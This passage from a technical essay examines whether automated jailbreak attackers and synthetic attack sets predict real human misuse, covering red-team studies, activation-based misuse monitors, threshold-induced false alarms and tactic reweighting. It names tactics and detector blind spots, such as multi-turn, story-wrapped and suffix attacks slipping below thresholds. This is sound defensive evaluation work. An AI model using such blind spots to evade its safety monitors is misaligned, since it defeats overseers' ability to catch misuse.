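A person has not quit if the company closed their account or if they return the next day. Persistence is better measured in refusals than in minutes, because a simulator can write its next message in seconds. Nasr and colleagues point out that an attempt takes far less effort for a program than for a person, and that automated attackers often make orders of magnitude more attempts. The simulator therefore needs a stopping rule based on real behaviour rather than on the tester's computing budget.

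The public logs support only part of this test. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no times or user identifiers, so a tester can use it to study what a user does next in a conversation but not whether they came back later. WildChat records times, exact model versions and hashed IP addresses, but returning users are still hard to follow by address. Even account logins may not reveal that a new account belongs to someone who was refused on an old one. A tester who can't link accounts should record this kind of return as unmeasured rather than zero.

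### When the target model has changed

Even a perfect simulator can look unrealistic if the target model is different, as in Mehri and colleagues' comparison. In a replay, the conversations diverge after the first simulated message.

Suppose that 30% of people quit after each refusal and everyone stops after succeeding. If the old model gives in to 20% of retries, people make about 1.6 more tries on average after the first refusal. If the new model gives in to only 2%, the same people would make about 2.2. A simulator that copied them perfectly would therefore make about 40% more tries against the new model than people made in the old model's log, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the simulator was too persistent.

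Comparing only the next move avoids this problem, because the real person and the simulator have seen the same refusal. Comparing the share who quit after each refusal, instead of the total number of tries, also helps. But that share can depend on how the model refuses. In Kireyev's data for one GPT-4 Turbo version, short refusals reduced the chance of another message by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6. The share also depends on the users. With the same version of GPT-4o, refusals reduced the chance of another message by 7.6 points in general traffic and by 2.9 in a sample with more risky requests.

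If the developer has kept the exact model and safeguards in the log, using them would remove the problem, but it would not show whether the simulator will react realistically to a new model. *ConvApparel* (2026), a benchmark for simulated shoppers, proposes testing this with counterfactual validation, which checks whether simulated users become more frustrated and critical, as people do, when a bad assistant replaces a good one.

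A developer could do the same with attackers by running two versions of its assistant at once and comparing how people and simulators react to each. Making one version answer dangerous requests would be irresponsible, but the versions can differ in how they word their refusals.

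## Testing whether results on synthetic attacks predict results on real ones

A synthetic attacker's resemblance to real ones is only indirect evidence of predictive validity, the degree to which results on synthetic attacks predict results on real ones. An attacker can use the same tactics as people and react to refusals as they do, yet succeed more or less often than they do, perhaps because it writes more clearly than most people. An attacker that resembles nobody may still do best against the systems that people find easiest to break.

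A forecast can be right in one way and wrong in another. Suppose a developer tests four versions of an assistant with two automated attackers and later learns how often real attempts succeeded:

| Version | Real attempts | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| 2 | 2% | 20% | 3% |
| 3 | 4% | 40% | 4% |
| 4 | 8% | 80% | 4% |

Attacker A's rates are ten times too high, but they rank the versions correctly, and dividing them by ten gives the real rates. Attacker B's average rate, 3.75%, matches the real average, but its rates don't help a developer choose between versions. A developer who tested only one version could not tell which attacker's rates were better for predicting the real ones.

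### People and programs against the same systems

The most direct test is to have people and programs attack several systems with the same harmful requests. Li, Han and colleagues did this in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), using 240 requests from HarmBench and four defences designed to make Llama 3 8B, a small model from that year, harder to jailbreak. Professional red teamers had 30 minutes per request in a chat interface, and up to three could try the same request. The programs were six published attacks.

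| Defence | People | Best single program | At least one program |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

No single correction factor would convert the programs' success rates into human ones. On DERTA, people succeeded with 1.3 times as many requests as the six programs combined, but on RR they succeeded with 6.2 times as many. A developer who applied the DERTA factor to RR would have predicted a human success rate of about 11%, but the actual rate was 52%.

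Li and colleagues warn against using automated success rates as a proxy for human ones, noting that Cygnet resisted the attack programs better than RR did but human attackers worse. This is the least reliable comparison in the study. Cygnet was closed to outsiders, so its automated results come from its developers' own paper. The developers tested only some of the six programs and may have given the model different instructions.

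Without Cygnet, attacks by people and by programs ranked the remaining three defences in the same order. This is weak evidence of agreement, since two unrelated orderings of three items match one time in six. The programs' results also gave little indication of how much the defences differed against human attackers. Programs succeeded on only four more requests against LAT than against RR, while people succeeded on 57 more.

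The number of turns probably explains much of the gap. Each program had to succeed within a single turn, while about 92% of people's successes on these requests took more than one. The result therefore doesn't apply directly to newer attackers that plan whole conversations, but it shows that a forecast can fail badly when the attacker lacks an option that every user has. Other differences favoured the programs. Two could see the model's internal workings, which people could not, and Li and colleagues applied stricter checks to people's successes. The people were unusually skilled, and most had tested at least three leading models before release, so their success rates are a poor estimate of what ordinary users would achieve.

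Li and colleagues counted about 700 successful jailbreaks by people but released only 537 of the conversations, so roughly a quarter are missing. They removed many conversations about biology, chemistry and computer security because the content was sensitive. A tester can replay the rest against a new model to see whether old jailbreaks still work, but the payloads most relevant to severe misuse are the most likely to be missing. The later messages in each conversation also respond to answers that the new model may never give. Because the set contains only successes, nobody can calculate a human success rate from it.

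Nasr and colleagues provide a more recent comparison. Their contestants and their automated search both attempted 29 prompt-injection scenarios, with these results:

- At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario.
- The automated search succeeded in 69%.
- The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.
- The two other people who attempted all 29 did worse than the search.

People beat the program easily, narrowly or not at all, depending on how we count. The 100% figure treats all contestants as a single attacker, and one scenario could have hundreds of them. If 200 people each have a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%. The program ran only once per scenario, with up to 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues think it would do significantly better with several independent runs, because its results varied a lot from run to run.

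The comparison with individuals is fairer but includes only three people. The best of them beat the search by about two scenarios. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others, and the contest rewarded them for short prompts, an incentive that didn't apply to the search.

These totals don't show whether the search failed in the scenarios where people struggled, so a tester can't use them alone to judge how well it predicts human results. If only a few contestants solved the nine scenarios where the search failed, it would be a useful guide to difficulty despite its lower total. If most contestants solved them quickly, the search was probably missing a tactic that people find obvious. A tester should therefore compare results scenario by scenario, using the share of people who succeeded in each one. The search and the contestants should have the same number of tries and the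 same judge.

### Training on synthetic attacks and testing on real ones

A developer with records of real misuse doesn't need to recruit anyone to test whether results on synthetic attacks predict results on real ones. It can train a detector only on synthetic attacks and then measure how many real ones the detector catches. A low score could mean that the synthetic attacks are unrealistic or that real attacks are harder to detect. To separate these explanations, the developer can train a second detector on a similar amount of data that includes real attacks and test both detectors on the same real cases.

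*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison. The researchers, who work at the AI company Reflection AI, built a small classifier to monitor its model Beam. The classifier reads Beam's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, and scores each token for signs of harmful hacking.

Alfano and colleagues trained their full monitor on 17,212 conversations from an automated red-teaming campaign, 27,994 from deployment, and 7,181 from two vendors, Gray Swan and Handshake. A language model divided each conversation into chunks and labelled each chunk as harmful or harmless. They then set the monitor's thresholds to flag at most 1% or 5% of harmless conversations in a separate validation set.

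| Source of test conversations | Harmful ones caught (1% setting) | Harmful ones caught (5% setting) | Harmless ones flagged (5% setting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic campaign | 92.1% | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment | 72.7% | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan | 77.0% | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Handshake | 93.2% | 98.1% | 9.6% |

At the stricter setting, the monitor missed 8% of harmful conversations from the synthetic campaign and 27% of those from deployment. Deployment conversations also caused more false alarms, even though they made up over half of the training set. The false-alarm figure for Gray Swan is very uncertain, with a standard error of nearly nine points.

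An appendix separates the effect of the training data from the difficulty of the test. It scores each detector by its detection rate averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score s converts back to an average detection rate like this:

average detection rate = 0.95 · (2s − 1) + 0.05

Alfano and colleagues first varied conditions within the synthetic campaign. They trained one detector on conversations in which a language model made up the output of software tools, then tested it on conversations in which the tools really ran. Its average detection rate was about 2 points lower than that of a detector trained on conversations with real tools, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest loss, between 5 and 6 points, came from training on conversations generated by a DeepSeek model and testing on Beam's. Switching between direct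 and adversarial requests made very little difference.

They then trained one detector on about 325,000 chunks from the campaign alone and another on about 316,000 chunks from all the sources. The converted scores are:

| Training data | Tested on campaign | Tested on deployment and vendor data |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign only | 88% | 43% |
| All sources | 87% | 69% |

The campaign-only detector's score fell by 45 points outside the campaign. Adding the other sources to the training data recovered 26 of those points and lowered the score on the campaign itself by about one point. The remaining 19-point drop may be because the test cases outside the campaign were harder, or because the mixed training set still had too few examples like them. Two other detector designs showed the same pattern, with gains of 17 and 24 points from mixed training.

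This is the clearest evidence here that a synthetic set can fail to represent other data. It also shows the limits of checking a synthetic set against variations of itself. A developer who ran only the tests within the campaign would have seen losses of a few points at most and might have concluded that the detector would work almost anywhere.

The experiment doesn't show what was wrong with the campaign data. Users in deployment may have asked for different kinds of hacking help, used different tactics, or had conversations in a different format. A tester could narrow this down by matching the payloads in the two sets and rerunning the comparison. The second column also combines deployment with vendor data, so it doesn't test real misuse alone. The same process labelled every source, so any misuse it fails to recognize would be missing from both training and testing.

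Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested similar detectors for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and deliberately made every test set differ from the training data. Harmless training prompts, for example, came from one Google product and harmless test prompts from another. They compared the detectors with language models instructed to do the same job. These are the shares of attacks that their chosen detector and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed:

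| Attacks | Chosen detector | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Publicly known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests a model worked into a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The detector does much better than Flash on known jailbreaks but much worse on the stories. Although both sets carry payloads from the same collection of short attacks, a tester who used only one set would reach the opposite conclusion from a tester who used only the other. Neither set consists of real misuse, so the study doesn't show which system would catch more of it, but it does show that a result on one synthetic set may not even predict the result on another.

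A detector that works on synthetic attacks can also fail on real ones because of its own design. One earlier design missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. Kramár and colleagues reduced the miss rate on long attacks to 3% by changing how the detector combines scores across a prompt, without training it on any long prompts. Testers should therefore try more than one kind of detector before attributing poor results on real attacks to the synthetic ones.

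### What detectors learned from the DARPA data

Researchers building systems to detect break-ins on computer networks had a similar problem in the late 1990s. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared such systems in 1998 and 1999, with funding from DARPA, the American defence research agency. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes the second comparison. The laboratory built a test network that imitated a small government site, recorded three weeks of training data and two weeks of test data, and launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types. The systems raised fewer than ten false alarms a day.

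In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh called the evaluations a monumental undertaking but objected that the evaluators had published relatively little about how they validated the test data. Without that information, nobody could tell whether ten false alarms a day on the test network meant there would also be ten a day on a real one.

*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) compared the simulated traffic with real traffic from a university department's server. It found signs that a system could detect some new attacks through artefacts of the simulation. Several technical fields had a much narrower range of values in the simulated traffic than in the real traffic.

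The best-known quirk involves a packet's "time to live", a counter that each router reduces by one so that lost packets don't circulate forever. According to KDnuggets (2007), a data-mining newsletter, every malicious packet had a value of 126 or 253, while almost every harmless one had 127 or 254. An extra router on the attack traffic's path through the test network would explain the difference. A detector could separate attacks from ordinary traffic almost perfectly by reading this counter, without learning anything about break-ins.

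People kept using the data after these faults were published. Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, still described it as widely used ten years after its creation. They also noted that the simulated background traffic lacked the damaged and unusual packets found on real networks. A detector that treats anything odd as an attack would do well on such clean data but raise constant false alarms on a real network.

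Synthetic jailbreaks could easily contain a similar giveaway. If a developer takes its attacks from a language model and its harmless conversations from a chat log, a detector could score almost perfectly by recognizing the language model's tidy spelling and punctuation. To check for this, the developer can train a simple classifier on features that should not matter, such as length, punctuation and opening words. If that classifier separates attacks from harmless conversations well, a high score on the test set is little evidence that the detector can recognize attacks.

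### Holding out a whole source

Most researchers test a detector on a random sample held out from their data. This prevents the detector from memorizing the test examples, but it can still rely on giveaways, because the test examples come from the same sources as the training ones. Holding out a whole source is a stricter test. The tester trains the detector on every source except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each source.

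*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compares random splits with holding out whole datasets, using 18 public datasets that contain about 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts. The classifiers used the activations of four open models, and Fomin measured their performance by AUC, the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. A classifier based on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 with the usual random split and 0.912 with whole datasets held out, so the chance of scoring such a pair in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across the four models, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

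Another classifier, trained to identify the dataset a prompt came from, was right up to 96.6% of the time. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognizing the dataset was often enough to classify a prompt correctly. This can't be the only reason for the gap, since accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

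False alarms rose sharply on one source of real text, a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, when the training data included no Enron emails. The classifier wrongly flagged 17.4% of the emails as malicious, compared with 0.8% when it had been trained on other Enron emails. The two figures come from different samples, but sampling error could not explain a difference this large.

The drop was hard to predict, so a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount from its test results. On the datasets that Fomin could test both ways, accuracy fell by 1 to 25 points. The choice of model also mattered. With one whole dataset of prompt injections held out, the classifier based on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks in it, while the one based on a small Qwen model caught none.

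Part of the overall drop in AUC may come from how Fomin calculated it. The calculation pools scores from separate classifiers, one for each held-out dataset. If one classifier tends to give higher scores than another, pooling will put some prompts in the wrong order even if each classifier works well by itself. The drops on individual datasets don't involve pooling, so the gap is real, but the 8.0 to 16.5 points are less exact than they look.

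Fomin tried seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their sources, and none came close to eliminating the gap. Fomin also warns that the quality of the test depends on the choice of sources. If several datasets share the same way of writing attacks, holding out one of them is a weak test, because the classifier can learn that style from the others.

A tester can check an automated attacker against human sources such as a chat log, contest records and a hired red team's logs. The most important test trains a detector only on the automated attacker's output and holds out all the human sources. The tester should also hold out one human source at a time while training on the others. Suppose a detector trained on contest and red-team records loses 10 points on the chat log, and one trained on synthetic attacks loses 12. The synthetic attacks are then nearly as good a guide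 to the chat log as other people's attacks. Without this comparison, the tester might attribute the whole 12-point loss to the automated attacker.

### False alarms on real traffic

A detector's result also depends on the harmless prompts used to set its threshold. To allow 5% false alarms, a developer usually collects harmless prompts, finds the score that 95% of them fall below, and flags anything above it. The false-alarm rate will stay near 5% only if real users' harmless messages get similar scores.

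Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond AUROC* with five detectors on four open models from 2023 and 2024. They set each threshold using 200 prompts from Dolly, a tidy collection of instructions written for training chatbots, and then applied it to harmless prompts from real users. One recent detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, depending on the model. Chance error from using only 200 prompts to set the threshold could have raised the rate to about 9%, but no higher. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 detector-model combinations flagged more than 5% of the harmless prompts.

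The high false-alarm rates had also made the detectors look better at catching attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds using real users' prompts, false alarms fell to about 5%, but MTK's average detection rate on Llama 2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. At a stricter limit of 1% false alarms, none of the four detectors that read a model's internal signals caught more than 42% of attacks on average.

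Averages also hid large differences between kinds of attack. MTK on Llama 3 caught only 0.2% of one family of attacks, which adds computer-generated strings to a request, even though its AUC for that family was 0.918. The AUC was high because most of these attacks scored above most harmless prompts, but their scores were just below the threshold for detection. On Llama 2, detection of the same family jumped from 11% to 100% as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A small error in the threshold could therefore greatly change the forecast for that tactic.

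Adding the missing attacks to the detector's data sometimes helped and sometimes did harm. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 examples, half of them malicious. On Llama 3, replacing 200 of the malicious examples with ones from the missed family raised detection of that family from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered average detection of the other eleven families from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered average detection of the other families from 47% to about 10%, and also lowered detection of the targeted family. Good results on the attacks a developer added are therefore weak evidence of how well the detector catches other attacks.

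False alarm rates can also be lower than planned. The Reflection AI monitor, set to allow 5% false alarms, flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions by real users. Its threshold was set on harmless conversations that Alfano and colleagues describe as challenging, and ordinary programming is probably easier to recognize as harmless. At the same setting, the monitor flagged 6.9% of harmless conversations from deployment. Because rates can differ this much between kinds of real traffic, a test has to use traffic from the product that the safety claim is about.

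### What would count as passing

A developer should decide what counts as a good forecast before seeing the results, as with the tolerance for a divergence. The right standard depends on what the developer wants to predict.

| What the developer wants to predict | Result that would pass |
|---|---|
| The real success rate | Real rates on several systems fall within the forecast ranges, and the forecasts are more accurate than assuming that nothing has changed since the last version |
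| Which of two systems is safer | The order is right for nearly all pairs of systems whose real rates clearly differ |
| How well a detector will work | A detector trained on synthetic attacks catches nearly as many real ones as a detector trained on real attacks, with the same false-alarm rate on the product's own traffic |
| Which tactics are most dangerous | The tactics that work best for people also rank near the top for the automated attacker, and no common human tactic is missing |

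The ranges in the first row must be narrow enough to be useful, because a forecast that 0% to 50% of attempts will succeed would pass almost any test.

For the second row, the number of systems matters more than the number of attacks on each. Two unrelated orderings of four systems have a one in 24 chance of matching, or about 4%, so a perfect match on four systems is the least that would count as evidence at the usual 5% level. Successive versions of one product may also share weaknesses, so a tester may learn less from four of them than from four quite different systems.

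The third row needs a margin. For example, the developer might accept a detector that catches up to five percentage points fewer real attacks. If both detectors actually catch 90%, the tester would then need roughly 450 independent real attacks for an 80% chance of showing that the difference is within the margin. Testing both detectors on the same attacks usually reduces this number, while repeated attempts by the same people increase it. The Reflection AI detector trained only on the synthetic campaign would clearly fail, because its average detection rate on the other sources was 26 percentage points lower than that of the detector with mixed training.

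An automated attacker shouldn't have to predict people's results better than other people can. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29 of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, only the best beat the search, so a prediction based on any one of them could have been quite wrong about the others. A fair standard is a real-to-real baseline, which measures how well the success rate of one random half of the human attackers predicts the other half's. If the two halves typically differ by eight percentage points, an automated attacker that comes within eight points of the human rate predicts it as well as a second group of people would.

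Passing this test applies only to the range of systems tested. If real success rates on those systems ran from 1% to 10%, the result is good evidence about another system in that range. It is much weaker evidence about a new system with a synthetic success rate of one in 100,000, because real attacks may succeed too rarely on that system for anyone to check the forecast.

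## Correcting the attacker and keeping it current

A developer whose automated attacker differs too much from real users can reweight existing results, seed the attacker with real tactics, combine several attackers, or train one on real logs. Each option takes more work than the one before, so it makes sense to start with reweighting, which needs no new attacks.

### Reweighting existing results

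Take the five tactics from the earlier comparison of real and synthetic shares, now with a success rate for each tactic the attacker used:

| Tactic | Real share | Synthetic share | Synthetic success rate | Weight | Contribution to real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 40% | 5% | 1% | 8 | 0.4 points |
| Role-play | 35% | 40% | 4% | 0.88 | 1.4 points |
| Gradual escalation | 15% | 10% | 10% | 1.5 | 1.5 points |
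| Encoding | 5% | 45% | 2% | 0.11 | 0.1 points |
| Other | 5% | 0% | Unknown | Undefined | Unknown |

The raw success rate, averaged over the synthetic shares, is 3.55%. Importance weighting estimates the real rate by multiplying each attempt's result by a weight:

w(t) = p(t) / q(t)

Here p(t) is tactic t's share of real attempts and q(t) is its share of synthetic ones. Each direct request gets a weight of eight, and each encoded attempt gets a weight of about one-ninth. With these weights, the four known tactics contribute 3.4 percentage points to the real success rate.

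The two figures are close only by luck. The attacker wrote too few direct requests and too many encoded ones, but neither tactic succeeds often, so the errors nearly cancel. If encoding succeeded 20% of the time, the raw rate would be 11.65% and the known tactics would contribute only 4.3 points.

Reweighting can't fill in the missing "other" row, because its weight would be 5% divided by zero and there are no results to multiply by it. The real success rate is 3.4% if all the "other" attempts fail and 8.4% if they all succeed. A program that rescales the known shares to add up to 100% will report about 3.6%. That figure is correct only if the missing tactics work as well as the average known one, and there is no evidence that they do.

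*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) formally states the requirement that evaluation data include every kind of case that occurs in deployment. It also assumes that each kind of case has the same distribution of outcomes in both settings. For attacks, this means synthetic role-play attempts must succeed as often as real ones. If people's role-play attempts succeed only 1% of the time, the role-play row should contribute 0.35 points instead of 1.4. The developer can check this assumption by running a few hundred real attempts of each common tactic against the same system.

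Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where the sums run over all synthetic attempts. In the example, 1,000 synthetic attempts carry the information of about 240. The main problem is the 50 direct requests, which stand in for 400. One extra success among them would raise the estimated real rate by 0.8 points.

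This formula is only a rule of thumb. *balance* (2023), which describes a program for weighting survey data, notes that a closely related measure assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, argue that the formula depends on so many assumptions that it can hardly be considered even a reasonable approximation. In the example, direct requests almost always fail, so they add less noise than their weights suggest, and the true figure is about 480. It would be lower than 240 if the heavily weighted attempts had the most variable results.

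Here the developer can solve most of the problem by writing 350 more direct requests, which would raise the effective sample size to about 960. Any errors in the estimated shares of real attempts would remain. If gradual escalation made up 22% of real attempts instead of 15%, it would contribute 2.2 points instead of 1.5.

Skipping the coding and having a classifier estimate the weights from the full text can fail. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried something similar with embeddings from four safety classifiers. For three of them, a simple model separated the old prompts from the new ones perfectly, so every weight fell to the lowest value the program allowed and the reweighting had no effect.

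The old and new prompts in Leong's test were easy to separate because the old ones were harmless and the new ones harmful. But classifiers can also tell simulated users from real ones over 90% of the time, so the same failure could easily occur with synthetic attacks. Weights based on a few coded tactics are cruder but less likely to fail this way.

### Seeding the attacker with real tactics

If the attacker never uses a tactic, the developer can give it examples of that tactic. The best-known large attempt at this is *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which extracted tactics from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. It began with single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, and kept 16,854 prompts that got a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model.

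The researchers read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched every prompt for these tactics and any new ones, quoting the relevant words and defining each new tactic. It found 105,438 instances, about six per prompt. A program grouped them into 5,688 clusters by the similarity of their definitions.

WildTeaming makes a new attack by drawing several tactics at random and having a language model apply them to a plain harmful request. Two filters then remove attacks that no longer match the request or no longer contain harmful content. The remaining attacks can combine tactics that no user in the logs combined.

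This improved coverage. The WildTeaming attacker's successful attacks on a 2023 version of GPT-4 used 39 clusters of tactics, compared with 29 for PAIR, an attacker that invents and revises its own prompts. On Vicuna-7B, an open model from the same year, the figures were 55 and 27. *WildTeaming at Scale* defined the clusters itself, which may favour its own method, but its attacker also did better at finding several clearly different attacks on the same request.

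The count of 5,688 clusters probably overstates how many distinct tactics people use. The two logs had 2,526 and 3,903 clusters when counted separately, so only about 740 appeared in both. Two groups of chatbot users are unlikely to have so few tactics in common. More likely, the program put slightly different descriptions of the same tactic into separate clusters.

Recombining tactics may also distort how often each one appears. *WildTeaming at Scale* built its training set by applying two to seven randomly chosen tactics to each request. If every cluster is equally likely to be chosen, a tactic that appears in 10% of real prompts will appear in under 0.1% of synthetic ones. Random choice also breaks up the combinations people prefer, since rare tactics in the logs often appeared alongside a few dominant ones. In the main attack experiment, every attack included one fixed tactic, regardless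 of how often real users used it. A filter had also removed failed and multi-turn attempts from the logs.

A developer who needs realistic frequencies can instead pick a real attempt at random and apply its whole combination of tactics to a new payload. This keeps the real frequencies and pairings of tactics but produces no new combinations. It also reproduces the source's biases, so an attacker seeded this way from Zhu and colleagues' 28 jailbreaks would use ciphers about two-thirds of the time.

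There is good evidence that synthetic examples seeded with a few real ones can help against real traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that the security company Sangfor updates this way. Staff collect at least 30 examples of each new jailbreak tactic. Language models then work out how the tactic changes a request and apply it to harmful and harmless requests from ten categories.

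The tests used real production traffic and a few harmless cases written by staff. On role-play, the original guardrail caught 97.4% of harmful requests but flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. The updated version caught 97.7% and flagged 1.7%. The synthetic examples evidently trained it to detect harm within role-play instead of treating all role-play as harmful.

This supports using seeding to cover a known tactic, but Ming and colleagues did not test whether the synthetic set had realistic frequencies. They deliberately used equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. The method also failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that generated the examples were weak in that language.

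### Combining several attackers

Different attackers may have opposite faults. Suppose a second attacker uses 70% direct requests, 20% role-play and 10% gradual escalation. Its total variation distance from the real shares is 0.30, compared with 0.45 for the first attacker. An equal mixture of the two has a distance of 0.175, because one attacker's surplus of direct requests offsets the other's shortage. The mixture still lacks the "other" tactics, since neither attacker uses them.

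*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) combines outside collections with synthetic conversations because no single collection covers the known multi-turn strategies. The synthetic conversations add attacks that are rare elsewhere, such as a sudden harmful request in an ordinary conversation. This is a sensible way to build coverage, but it means the designers' choices determine how common each tactic is in the dataset.

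Mixing attackers helps little when they share faults, as simulated users often do. Sangfor draws on three models from different companies, partly for variety and partly because each model refuses some requests. But a model from another company may not add a missing tactic, so the developer should measure how often each attacker uses each tactic before paying to run another.

A very strong attacker belongs in the collection for finding weaknesses, but its success rate should stay out of any average meant to represent users. For example, during training, OpenAI's GPT-Red was often given the probabilities the target model assigned to its own words. Wallace and colleagues say they tailored its access to match a realistic attacker's, but people using a chat app don't normally see these probabilities.

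### Training an attacker on real logs

The remedy that takes the most resources is to train the attacker to write like real users. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) built an attacker at Meta that can give up some of its success to write prompts closer to a chosen set. They call this closeness fidelity and measure it with perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict a text.

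They first trained GPT-2, a small older model, on user prompts from ShareGPT. They then compared how predictable the real and synthetic prompts were to this model:

Fidelity = (1/P) Σ PPL_real / PPL_p

Here PPL_real is the perplexity of the real prompts, PPL_p is the perplexity of the attacks written for policy p, and P is the number of safety policies. A fidelity of 1 would mean the attacks were as predictable as real prompts, and 0.5 would mean their perplexity was roughly twice as high.

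| Attacker | Average success rate | Distinct topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained on successful attacks | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Also trained to prefer realistic ones | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |

Training for success alone made the attacks less like user prompts. Hu and colleagues then gave the attacker pairs of successful attacks and trained it to prefer the more predictable one. Fidelity rose from 0.433 to 0.553, and the success rate fell by about five points. Another method mixed the ShareGPT model's word choices into an untrained attacker's. It worked less well, raising fidelity only from 0.475 to 0.498 while cutting the success rate from 21.1% to 12.6%.

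Fidelity in this sense is a weak measure of realism. An attacker that repeated one typical prompt a thousand times would score well, because the formula ignores the mix of tactics. ShareGPT also contains mostly ordinary requests, so a score based on it penalizes encoded text even if real misusers often encode their requests. A developer could instead train the small model on a reference set of misuse attempts, but would still need to compare tactic shares separately.

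An attacker trained on real logs also won't learn from what is missing in them, such as misuse the company never detected. It may memorize private text or copy a few prolific users. The developer should therefore remove personal details, limit how much data each person contributes, and set aside data from some people and from the most recent weeks for testing.

A developer with good logs may not need a trained attacker, because it can replay real conversations to a new model and have the model write only the next reply, as Williams and colleagues did. A trained attacker is more useful when the test has to continue past that reply.

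### How quickly attacks change

*JailbreaksOverTime* trained a detector on attacks from early 2023 and left it unchanged for nine months. The share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining the detector every week on new examples it had labelled itself fixed most of this, and using human labels instead did no better. With thresholds set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of attacks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged one.

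Self-labelling worked because the detector started with a month of human-labelled data and the attacks changed slowly. When it started with only one week of human labels, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught by a detector that never retrained. Starting with less human-labelled data evidently led it to train on its own labelling errors.

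The data probably made the task easier than it would be in practice. Most of the attacks came from 76 templates, which the benchmark sampled 3,000 times using votes on a jailbreak website. Each template appeared about 40 times on average, so a detector that learned to recognize a template early would catch the later copies. The study also left out multi-turn attacks and people who adapt to the detector.

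Sangfor faced new threats much more often. Between April and June 2026, its guardrail needed updates for 15 new tactics or kinds of harmful content, about one every four days. The automated process handled 14 of them, taking 16 to 24 hours per update, including about two hours of staff time. The same work had previously taken 40 to 90 hours. The two studies count different things, so comparing them doesn't show that attacks now change faster. But a synthetic attack set could miss several real threats within a month.

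### Detecting a change in traffic

A developer can watch for changes without labelling every conversation. Leong's monitor compares the last 100 or 200 scores from a safety classifier with an earlier reference set and raises an alarm when the largest gap between their cumulative distributions exceeds a threshold. In 800 simulated runs, it detected 86.8% of changes without a false alarm on a matching unchanged stream. With a window of 100 scores, it took about 40 prompts on average to detect a change.

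These changes were much larger than most real ones because each stream switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. If one message in 1,000 is an attempt at misuse, about 90% of 100-message windows contain none, so the monitor has almost nothing to detect. More varied ordinary traffic also multiplied false alarms by 5.4 until Leong recalibrated the monitor.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, look only at attack prompts and ask whether any known attack method explains them. For each known method k, they calculate the share of its past examples that are at least as unusual as the new prompt. This share is a p-value, pₖ. They then average the evidence against each method over the last ten prompts:

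Eₖ = (1/10) Σ −ln pₖ

The detector raises an alarm only if even the best-fitting known method has an Eₖ above the threshold for three prompts in a row. Switching from one known method to another should therefore not cause a lasting alarm. This helps a developer who wants to find missing tactics rather than changes in how often known ones are used.

The ten-prompt detector found 45.8% of new attack methods. An alternative that accumulates evidence over the whole stream found 64.8%, but old attacks can keep influencing its results after the stream switches to a new method. Both need a stream of prompts already identified as attacks. They may also work less well on a product's combined traffic, which mixes many people's attempts, because the ten-prompt detector can classify a mixture of known methods as a new one. Running that detector separately on each account would help, at least for people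 who make a dozen or more attempts.

### When attackers use AI too

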